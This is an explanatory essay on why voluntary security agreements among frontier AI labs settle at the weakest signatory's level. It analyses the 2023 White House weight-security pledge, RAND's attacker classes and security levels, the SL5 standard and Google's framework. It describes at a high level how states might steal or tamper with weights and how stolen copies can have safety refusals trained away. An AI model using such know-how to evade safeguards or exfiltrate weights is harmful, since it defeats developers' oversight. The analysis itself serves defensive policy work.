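# Why shared security minimums settle at the level the weakest frontier AI lab accepts

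## What is a shared security minimum, and who has to agree to it?

A shared security minimum, or shared floor, is a level of protection that several AI developers all agree to meet. These developers are the frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. They are protecting the trained model, which is a set of files that a thief can copy. Since 2023, governments have several times brought these companies together around a common list of safety and security promises, and signing has been voluntary each time. A company that dislikes a clause can hold out for a weaker one or refuse to sign, which gives it some influence over what the others promise.

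### What a thief gets

The files contain the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training starts with numbers that are close to random and adjusts them, over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, until the model gives useful answers. Finding the right numbers accounts for most of the expense of making a model. Anyone with a copy of them, suitable chips and competent engineers can then run the model without the developer's help. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) described the weights as massive matrices that mostly sit in data centres, though some researchers at the time still kept them on their own machines and laptops.

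Some of a developer's safeguards run on its own servers, where it can screen requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A copy of the weights doesn't include these. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests (safety fine-tuning). A copy does include those, but whoever holds it can remove the refusals with further training. Thiergart considered this loss of safeguards much more serious than the loss of intellectual property. The developer can't patch the copy or switch it off, and may never learn who is using it. The same is true of weights that a company publishes on purpose, so a promise to guard weights only makes sense for models that the company intends to keep private.

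States have a reason to want a copy because it gives them a leading model without the cost of training one. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that Paul Nakasone, then head of the US National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models to get ahead. A state could also use an insider. Thiergart gave the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design.

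She also argued that the danger would outlast any American lead. Once AI systems do much of AI research, progress may speed up so sharply that a short delay decides who stays ahead. A state that has caught up then has a strong reason to tamper with its rival's model or training data. Unlike the argument from theft, this argument depends on a forecast of how fast automated research will go, and she admitted that nobody knows how long a sabotaged leader would need to recover.

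Good security at one lab does little if another lab protects a comparable model less well. A state that wants a model of a given ability needs only one copy, so it can target the lab whose weights are easiest to steal. A lab can improve its own security but not its competitors', which is the basic case for a shared minimum that covers all of them. A second reason is that part of the harm from a theft falls on people outside the company. A company has commercial reasons to guard its weights, but they give it little reason to spend money on protecting those people.

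### Floors, policies, standards and laws

Under a shared security minimum, several companies make the same promise, and each is bound only by its own agreement. A company's own security policy can look similar, but the company writes it alone and can rewrite it alone. A technical standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, describes how to do a job well, but a company has to follow it only if it adopts the standard or a customer or legislature requires it. A law applies to a company whether or not the company agrees to it.

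Four agreements since 2023 come closest to a shared floor for frontier labs:

- July 2023, the White House voluntary commitments, which include one on protecting unreleased weights. The Biden administration obtained them from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, among them Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, according to a copy of the government's fact sheet on Longterm Wiki.
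- May 2024, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced them with sixteen developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia.
- July 2025, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission invited every company that offers general-purpose models in the EU to sign, though the chapter on security concerns only the makers of the most capable ones.
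- September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explained). President Trump put it to the heads of leading technology companies over lunch, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed.

The EU code differs from the others because a company that declines to sign it still has duties under the EU's AI Act. The Accord is also unusual, because none of the four layers of controls and audits described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) concerns stolen weights. It is relevant here as a recent, well-reported case of labs agreeing on a common text.

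Security minimums, standards and laws also overlap. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the text of the 2023 commitments, the companies promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards. They intended their promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and each was free to promise more. The administration described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, but Ee and O'Brien left open whether they would help or hinder regulation.

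A shared minimum needs a common level, or at least a common description of one. In December 2026 the signatories of the Accord undertook to have "minimum internal standards" for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Read literally, that promise requires each company to have a minimum, and six companies could keep it with six different ones.

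### The consent rule

Under a consent rule, a text binds only those who agree to it, so each party can refuse any demand. Ordinary contracts and most treaties work this way, whereas legislation binds even the companies that opposed it. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Mascellino noted that it creates no new regulatory requirements. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the pledges were still voluntary in December, after the companies had agreed on dates for carrying them out.

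Refusals under such a rule can be hard to see from outside. In 2023 the signatories disagreed about open release. Meta had published the weights of some of its most advanced models for anyone to download, while most of the others were more reluctant. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the announcement contained no details on how a company should decide whether to release weights, and they found the lack of consensus unsurprising. One would expect this omission if every signatory could strike out whatever it disliked, but outsiders can't tell from it who struck out what, or whether anyone proposed a clause on the subject.

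A drafter who understands the rule may also remove terms that others would reject before they have to object. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea for the 2026 Accord came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. He circulated a draft before the White House lunch, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it among the guests, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg described the result to reporters as "an accord that the whole industry could come to". A drafter with that aim has good reason to leave out anything a guest is likely to reject.

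Strictly, the only companies that have to agree are those whose signatures the organiser won't do without. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed in 2023. In 2026 Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign, and the Accord went ahead with six signatories. An organiser can in principle use this freedom to get a stricter text from a smaller group, but a company outside the group may be the one a thief would choose.

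### What labs do, what they would accept and what they say

A company's signature is poor evidence of how good its security is or how good the company wants it to be. A company's current practices can differ from the requirements it would accept if its rivals accepted them too, and both can differ from what it says in public.

Outsiders know little about how well labs currently protect their model weights. RAND, a US research institute, grades this protection from SL1, enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, enough to stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were at about SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some others much lower. She co-leads an industry group that works on SL5, so she was better placed than most to judge. But no lab states its level publicly, and her estimate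 is now a year and a half old.

A lab that would not tighten its security alone might accept a stricter requirement if its competitors do too. Strong security is slow and expensive, so a lab that adopts it alone loses ground. Thiergart thought that splitting staff into sealed compartments, as secret US government programmes do, would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount, and she doubted that frontier engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. If all the labs adopt such measures together, their relative positions may stay roughly the same.

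The least willing signatory, meaning the party that accepts the lowest requirement, can be the lab with better security. Suppose Lab A works at SL2 and would accept a requirement of SL3 if its rivals did. Lab B already works at SL3 but refuses to sign anything above SL2, perhaps because it wants to stay free to relax a control when a product launch is running late, or because its lawyers dislike written duties that outsiders can check. The strictest text both will sign is at SL2, and improving Lab A's defences would not change that.

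Public statements don't settle the matter either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the Accord and stressed to reporters that it was only "a start". Zuckerberg used the same words. Basu called Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate for slowing frontier development, so it seems unlikely that he and the Accord's main author had the same next step in mind. Under a consent rule, an executive can also call for strict requirements knowing that a competitor will reject them, while one who would privately accept strict requirements may say nothing, to avoid committing the company before the others have moved.

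This makes it harder to interpret an agreement that mostly repeats what companies already do. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the Accord's measures in some form or had promised them before. The least willing company may have been unwilling to accept anything new. Or the labs may have been ready to accept more, but nobody tested this because the draft came from one of them. The article doesn't break the measures down by company, so readers can't tell from it whether the Accord meant extra work for the lab that was furthest behind.

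### The question

If every lab must consent, the agreement can't demand more than the most reluctant lab will accept, more or less by definition. That doesn't determine how low the limit is, or whether anyone can change it. A reluctant lab may accept more once it is sure that its rivals will accept the same burden, and a government or a large customer may be able to penalize refusal. Defending model weights against a determined state may also require much more than any lab now does. If so, the signatories could agree on a minimum that improves security at the weakest lab and still leave every model vulnerable to a state.

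## What did the companies promise about model weights in 2023?

The third of the eight commitments in the 2023 White House text covers model weights in three sentences. The companies promise to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", control which staff may have access to them, detect insiders who mean harm, and store and use the weights in "an appropriately secure environment". The heading also commits them to "invest" in these safeguards but gives no amount.

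### The wording

The signatories called model weights core intellectual property, which tied the weights' protection to their commercial value and left out the harm to outsiders. The clause therefore requires a lot from a lab that depends on one model for its revenue, and less from a company that plans to publish its weights within a few months.

The word "unreleased" in the pledge is ambiguous. It most naturally covers any weights the company hasn't published, including those of a model it sells access to. But elsewhere the same document counts GPT-4 as released, although OpenAI had only let people use it through its own service and had never published the weights. If "released" means the same thing in both places, the pledge stops covering a model's weights when the product launches. The text doesn't rule this out, though it would be a strange thing to intend, since a thief has better evidence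 that a launched model is worth stealing.

The access clause limits the weights to "those whose job function requires it". Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege. It excludes some employees, such as sales staff, but the employer writes the job descriptions. If four hundred researchers at a lab run experiments on the weights, the lab can reasonably hold that all four hundred jobs require access. The clause also doesn't distinguish between running a model and copying its files. Many researchers only need to run the model, which a lab can let them do through an interface that doesn't expose the weights.

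Each company must also set up a "robust" programme for detecting insider threats, "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". The standard therefore depends on how each company already protects its secrets. A signatory that has guarded chip designs for decades with background checks, logs of every download and a team of investigators would have to do the same for its weights. A two-year-old start-up that protects its best secrets with passwords and a confidentiality agreement would only have to extend those to its weights. Only the word "robust" could rule that out, and the text doesn't define it.

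For a lab whose weights are its most valuable secret, the comparison is circular, because it measures the protection of the weights against itself. The clause requires the most of a diversified company that already guards something else well. It is also a promise about detection, so a company arguably meets it even if the alarm sounds only after the weights have been taken.

The last sentence of the pledge usefully covers "working with" the weights as well as storing them. A model in use has to be loaded onto many chips, and a company that secured only the stored copy would leave those other copies exposed. The rest of the sentence is loose. The environment must be "appropriately" secure, and its purpose is to "reduce the risk of unsanctioned release", which any security improvement does. The sentence also concerns only release, so it doesn't cover the danger Thiergart described, in which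 a state tampers with a rival's model by altering its weights.

### What is missing

The pledge doesn't specify which attackers a company has to stop or what level of protection it must provide, and anyone checking whether a company had kept the promise would need to know which attackers it covers. The document's introduction mentions "cyber and insider threats" and lists national security among its aims, but a cyber threat can be a teenager, a criminal gang or an intelligence service. RAND's security levels, published the following year, start from the class of attacker.

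The pledge on weights also includes no test, such as a simulated break-in that the company must withstand. According to the introduction, the companies were making their commitments "immediately", but the pledge sets no date by which the insider programme must be running and gives nobody the job of inspecting it. The sixth commitment requires the companies to publish reports on what their new models can do and where they fail, but the pledge on weights requires no comparable reports.

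The same document is more specific about red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It lists the subjects that companies must give significant attention to, including biological, chemical and radiological risks and the capacity of models to copy themselves. So the document's short length doesn't fully explain why it is vague about security.

A company would break the pledge if it gave its whole staff access to the weights of a covered model, or if it had no insider programme. In less obvious cases, it is hard to tell whether a company has broken it. According to Thiergart, some researchers still kept weights on laptops in 2025. Those laptops don't sound like an appropriately secure environment for the core property of a business, but we can't call this a breach without knowing which companies she meant, whether they had signed, and whether the pledge covered those models.

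### Which models it covered

The pledge covered only some of a company's weights. In the July 2023 text, any commitment that mentions particular models applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed, their promises therefore covered the weights of more powerful successors to GPT-4 and Claude 2, but not the weights of those two models.

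How many successor models the promise covers depends on what "current" means. If it means the frontier at any given time, the promise covers a model only when it beats everything already released. A company that always trailed the leader by six months would never have to protect any weights under the promise, however good its models became. Taken literally, this reading also excludes the leader's own model on release day, because a model can't be more powerful than itself. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers the trailing company as soon as it builds a model better than GPT-4. The second reading is more sensible, but the first fits the wording at least as well.

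The difference matters because a state might still want to steal a model that is six months behind. On the first reading, the pledge would apply to the leading lab but not to the trailing lab, which may have less money for security.

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the text for the companies that joined in September 2023, instead applies to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This closes the gap for companies that trail, since each signatory compares its next model with its own best one. It also includes models that no intelligence service would want. It would cover a better image generator from Adobe, one of the September signatories, but not the weights of GPT-4, which was still OpenAI's best model at the time. Neither text lists the companies it binds, so it's unclear whether the seven July signatories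 also accepted the new scope.

The September version kept the commitment on weights word for word. It also added that AI companies have different responsibilities depending on their roles, and that how a company manages risk under each commitment is specific to what each system can do. A company could fairly cite the second point when it gives a weaker model lighter protection, though the text contains no scale for deciding how much lighter. The commitments on red-teaming and sharing information were qualified so that companies would carry them out consistently with privacy law and existing contracts.

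### What the companies could show

Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the number of companies to sixteen. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what all sixteen had said publicly about keeping their promises. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording. Three concern model weights: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for them, has an insider threat detection programme, and limits access to the staff who need it.

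A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports, outside analysis and anything published after 31 December 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairings of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship at the end of 2024.

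The companies averaged 52% across all 30 indicators, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Their average on weight security was 17%, the lowest of the eight commitments and about half that of the next lowest, rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Eleven companies scored zero on weights: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored two points out of three, and no company scored all three. Google and Amazon must have scored one each, because a 17% average across the 16 companies works out to 8 of 48 possible points.

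The seven companies that signed in July 2023 met 8 of their 21 combinations, or 38%, and the nine that signed later met none of their 27. The 38% is more relevant to a question about frontier labs, because several of the later signatories barely train models of their own.

Weight security also looks worse beside the other commitments because of how the scoring handles companies to which a commitment doesn't apply. On watermarking, which had the highest average at 92%, a company that made no audio or images got the points automatically. The published averages for weight security include no such allowance. The paper's appendix gives Palantir all three weight-security points by default because it isn't a frontier developer, but the results list it among the eleven companies at zero, and both its overall score and the 17% average match that zero. If the default points had counted, the total would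 have been 11 of 48, or 23%.

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI its points for describing secure research environments and a service called AccessManager, which controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Microsoft got its points for model-specific security controls and for logging access requests. Only Anthropic got a point for an insider programme, which it had mentioned in its safety policy. It missed the point for limiting access because it discussed access-management tools in that policy without tying them to the weights. Amazon had described how it secures weights on its cloud service, but the researchers found nothing about insiders that was specific to Nova, its own family of models.

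The scoring is strict about whether a statement concerns weights but lenient about how strong the protection is. Anthropic earned its cybersecurity point partly for measures it was still implementing. The scoring also doesn't distinguish a programme that would stop a foreign intelligence service from one that would stop only a careless employee. The pledge doesn't make that distinction, so it would be hard for the scoring to make it and stay faithful to the pledge.

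### Silence and weakness

Companies may protect their weights well without telling anyone, an objection Wang and colleagues raise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they were doing, and they have a decent reason to keep quiet about security. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to its customers, but it scored zero because it had not said that it uses such a programme for its own AI systems. Nvidia lost the same point for much the same reason. It would be surprising if either company had no protection against insiders.

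The researchers answer that it is fair to judge the companies by what they disclose, because these were public promises by prominent companies that say they favour transparency. Each company also controls its own score, since it decides what to publish. The researchers' better argument is that each of the three indicators was met by at least one company. If Anthropic can mention an insider programme and OpenAI can describe how it controls access, they reason, others could probably disclose as much without making themselves less safe.

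That seems right for the existence of a programme, which tells an attacker very little. It is weaker for details, because one company publishing something doesn't prove that publishing it was harmless. The reply also defends the study only as a measure of disclosure. Neither a zero nor a point shows how hard a company's weights were to steal, because a company may have had measures it didn't publish, and nobody checked whether the published ones existed in practice or worked.

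A zero means even less for some companies. Nvidia, like Meta, had already published the weights of the model its scores were based on, Nemotron-4 340B, so it had no need to protect them. The pledge would still cover an unreleased successor, but a company is unlikely to write much about protecting weights it plans to publish.

### Later checks

Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise with newer evidence. The closest study is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the earlier one. It scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of openness, including whether a developer discloses how it prevents theft or unauthorised release of its weights. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this doesn't show that companies disclosed less about weights. The average also covers topics such as training data, energy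 use and terms of service, and the researchers had changed both the indicators and the set of companies.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its 37 indicators include the companies' record on the Seoul commitments, the EU code and a reporting scheme run by the G7 countries. None is about the 2023 pledge or devoted to the security of weights.

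Wang and colleagues had praised Anthropic for keeping a web page that matched its actions to its commitments. In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that the company had deleted the 2023 commitments from its site. A group called The Midas Project had noticed the deletion. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company still intended to honour the commitments.

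Anthropic states on the July 2026 version of its commitments page that it protects its models with two-party controls, which prevent any one person from accessing them alone, and that it validates each user's access. This might earn it the point for limiting access that it missed at the end of 2024. However, Anthropic lists these measures under the G7's code of conduct, not the 2023 pledge. A company can improve its security and disclosure for reasons largely unrelated to the pledge.

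### Was the vague wording a mistake?

One argument for loose wording is that companies can agree on it faster. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, several people called the commitments a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation. The commitments also let policymakers see how early versions of possible rules worked in practice. A text that specified controls for storing weights would have needed security engineers from every company to agree on the details, and in 2023 they had no accepted standard to copy.

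The wording also needed to be flexible because it had to suit both OpenAI, which trains frontier models, and Palantir, which as far as outsiders knew did not. Methods of attack change too, so a list of required controls from 2023 might by now commit companies to spending money in the wrong places. A general duty lets each company choose whatever works on its own systems and change it later.

The third argument is that disclosing security details helps attackers. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security could weaken it. If a lab announced which alarms it had installed and where, a thief would know what to avoid.

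Loose wording, however, lets companies comply without doing much. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks what labs do about safety, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often with weak measures. He gave the example of the promise to reward people who report flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta all had such schemes, but they excluded important problems such as tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The same could easily happen with weights, because "appropriately secure" is at least as loose a requirement and outsiders can see far less of what companies do.

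Vague wording also makes a promise hard to judge, even for people trying to be fair. The two scorers in the sixteen-company study disagreed on almost a quarter of their decisions, and they cite the commitments' ambiguity as a core reason. That figure covers all eight commitments, so the rate for weights alone may differ. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company met it. They also want duties to fit each company's role, and suggest that signatories report within six months on what they have done.

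Of the three arguments for vagueness, speed explains why a first text might be loose, but it is a poor reason to leave it loose for years. Flexibility is a reason to let companies choose their own methods, and secrecy is a reason to keep those methods out of public documents, perhaps with a confidential inspection instead of a published report. Neither is a reason to leave out the result the methods should achieve. The companies could have promised to keep their weights safe from a well-funded criminal group, or from a foreign intelligence service, without revealing any of their security controls. Such a promise would have been harder to sign, because a company could clearly break it.

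## What would protection against state attackers require?

The 2023 pledge did not define the attackers that labs should protect against. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind an operation. It then works out what a lab would need to stop each class and sets a matching security level (SL1 to SL5). The top two classes describe state operations. A lab needs SL4 to keep out an intelligence service's ordinary operations, and SL5 if the service has made that lab one of its few top priorities.

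### Five attackers, five levels

The table combines RAND's definitions of the attackers with a few of the measures RAND assigned to each level. Every level also includes the measures of the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Upper limit of the operation | Typical measures |
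|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with some professional skill, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with less money but real access | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
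| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

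A copy-resistant interface lets researchers run or adjust a model without direct access to its weights. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. The limit on outgoing data slows theft because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. If the hardware lets out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 200 days to remove a two-terabyte model, and the lab has that long to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

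An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, so an OC4 operation would cost at most about an eighth as much as training the model. A billion-dollar OC5 operation would have cost far more than training GPT-4, and makes sense only for a much more valuable model or for a state that can't get the chips to train its own. But these budgets may overstate the cost to a state, since it can reuse tools and access it has already paid for.

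A lab that reaches a security level can still be breached by the attackers that level is meant to stop. RAND defined SL4 as protection that can "likely thwart most standard operations" by leading state agencies. Suppose SL4 stops nine in ten such operations, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of seven attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The most capable states can run more than 100 such operations a year, though they have many other targets.

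### How RAND assigned the measures

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six people who worked on information security for national security agencies. From these interviews and a literature review, they listed 38 ways an attacker might get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as collecting a model's answers to imitate it. The others are access to isolated networks or stray signals, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

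The researchers could list an attack if they found a real case of it, if several experts knew of unpublished cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to appear soon.

They then estimated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score describes the chance that a single operation by the most capable member of the class would succeed against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't reach them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, and the researchers discarded opinions that known cases contradicted, so RAND described the scores as a "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than mathematical averages.

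Each defence's security level depended partly on the scores. If an attack scored above 1 for OC3 but not for OC1 or OC2, the defence against it generally went into SL3. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that plans only for criminals and disgruntled staff has no reason to defend against those eight, but a state could use any of them.

The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed on fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also said the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's levels are therefore a fair guide to what informed people expect, but a much less reliable forecast of whether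 SL4 would hold against a particular intelligence service.

RAND considered only theft and copying, so a lab could meet one of its levels and still be open to the kind of tampering Thiergart worried about. It called its lists of measures a starting point and warned against treating them as a complete standard. It also didn't say which level any given model needs. Protecting the weights does little to protect the methods behind them, which engineers know and discuss in meetings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for protecting these methods. They thought a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it judged the weights the more likely target. A state with enough chips might then steal the methods and train its own model.

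The feasibility scores also reflect what attackers could do in 2024. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart mentioned that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, a task she said people had considered relatively hard. If AI gives a criminal group abilities that only states used to have, a lab that stays at SL3 becomes less safe.

### Can a lab reach SL5?

RAND believed in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Labs sell their models over the internet, so they can't simply take them offline. Some of the necessary equipment didn't exist yet, although RAND avoided measures that needed new science. It expected a lab would probably need help from the national security community to put all the SL5 measures in place.

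Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 study, went further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He argued that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. He thought a data centre that could do both was unlikely without US government support, and named the Departments of Defense and Energy and the National Security Agency among the bodies that would have to take part. He estimated that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

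RAND has since found a partial exception. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that proven technologies are enough to build an SL5 facility today for running trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by one-way data links. Such a centre would have limited outside connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The facility is still only a design, and RAND advises starting detailed engineering and prototypes.

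So the 2024 verdict no longer applies to every use of a model. A government agency could plausibly run a finished model at SL5 for a small number of users, but no one has yet demonstrated how a lab could train a frontier model at SL5 or sell one to the public at that level.

### A standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, is trying to make training possible at that level. The first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), is meant to give labs the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A lab that had prepared could then switch to full protection within six months of deciding to. The group doesn't ask labs to work at SL5 before then, because the restrictions would slow them down and the threat may not yet justify it.

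The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes controls from a NIST catalogue for high-security organisations and adds requirements for AI. Its June 2026 web edition has 43 controls in ten families, covering work that a lab must begin years ahead. Later versions are meant to add the many other controls that SL5 needs.

Under the standard, a lab does its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. It keeps the weights there in "weight enclaves", where only tested and cryptographically signed code can run. Each enclave has a physical limit on how much data can leave it, which should prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences fail. Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and data above the limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that these requirements may make it impossible to train one model across distant data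 centres.

The buildings take years because much of the protection has to be built into the structure. A room in which people handle protected models needs a continuous enclosure with soundproofing, no windows unless safety codes require them, and shielding that blocks electromagnetic signals. Builders have to plan for this before they pour the floor, and most of the industry isn't doing so. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warned that the AI data centres then under construction were not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. The owner of a centre that opens without these features will have to pay for an expensive refit or do its SL5 work elsewhere.

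Chips pose a similar problem. The standard calls for AI processors that can block access from their host computer, prove which software they are running and resist physical tampering. Manufacturers must include those features before they send a design to the factory, so a lab that wants them in 2029 has to persuade a supplier well before then. Thiergart and colleagues say Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because part of their protection depends on a separate processor, and makers of commercial chips generally don't design them to resist attackers with physical access.

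Vetting staff is even harder. The standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, and only people at the top level may enter the protected areas without an escort, though they must go in pairs. To vet them, a company would use a questionnaire modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, but it could lawfully consult only sources open to private employers. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such vetting can ever be enough against a foreign intelligence service, or whether labs will need government help.

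Another unsolved problem is screening outside data for hidden attacks on a lab's models. Labs must do this screening, but according to the standard, the best available methods don't work against sophisticated attackers. The standard also requires labs to isolate incoming data and fund research into better detection, but a lab could comply fully and still be vulnerable to these attacks.

Security staff from several frontier labs worked on the draft, and the acknowledgments list Anthropic's deputy head of security and OpenAI's head of security. According to the document, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement makes it difficult for either company to claim it doesn't know what SL5 involves, but doesn't commit either one to adopting it.

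Drafters of a new agreement now have more documents to draw on than the companies did in 2023. For a workshop in July 2026, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3, on the SL5 standard and on a framework for data centre security from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Drafters could cite documents like these instead of asking for an "appropriately secure" environment.

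### Google's case for lower levels

Some models may not need protection against states, and Google has published the most detailed argument for this view. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026) recommends a minimum security level for each dangerous capability a model might reach. The recommendations are meant for the whole industry, and Google says its own security may often exceed them.

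- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: 2+.** The model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to raise the expected harm on a severe scale.
- **Cyberattacks: 2+.** The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to do the same.
- **Harmful manipulation: 2+.** The model can systematically change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings. Google calls this category exploratory.
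- **Speeding up AI research: SL3.** The model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate.
- **Automating AI research: SL4.** The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

Google's own grade, "2+", starts from SL2 and adds measures such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. These are meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. RAND's OC3 covers much the same attackers, so 2+ has nearly the same aims as SL3. But Google treats SL3 as a higher step, with further measures to stop any one person from reaching the weights alone and to prevent data from leaving. Google adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not their lists of measures, and it says only that 2+ "may include" the examples it gives, so an outsider would find it hard to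 say where 2+ ends and SL3 begins.

Google argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with biological and similar weapons have few resources, so they are unlikely to mount a theft on the scale of OC3. It also argues that a state with its own weapons scientists would gain less. Google concedes that a leak could be highly damaging, because some of these threats are very difficult to defend against.

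The weak point is the assumption that whoever steals a model will also be the one who uses it. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a blog post about labs' safety claims, considered SL3 appropriate for the models of its time because criminals might steal the weights and then publish them or otherwise let them spread. This objection has less force against 2+ than against plain SL2, because the extra measures in 2+ address well-resourced criminals, but it still applies to states. An intelligence service might steal a model for its general abilities and guard the copy badly, and a terrorist group could then obtain a tool it could never have stolen from Google.

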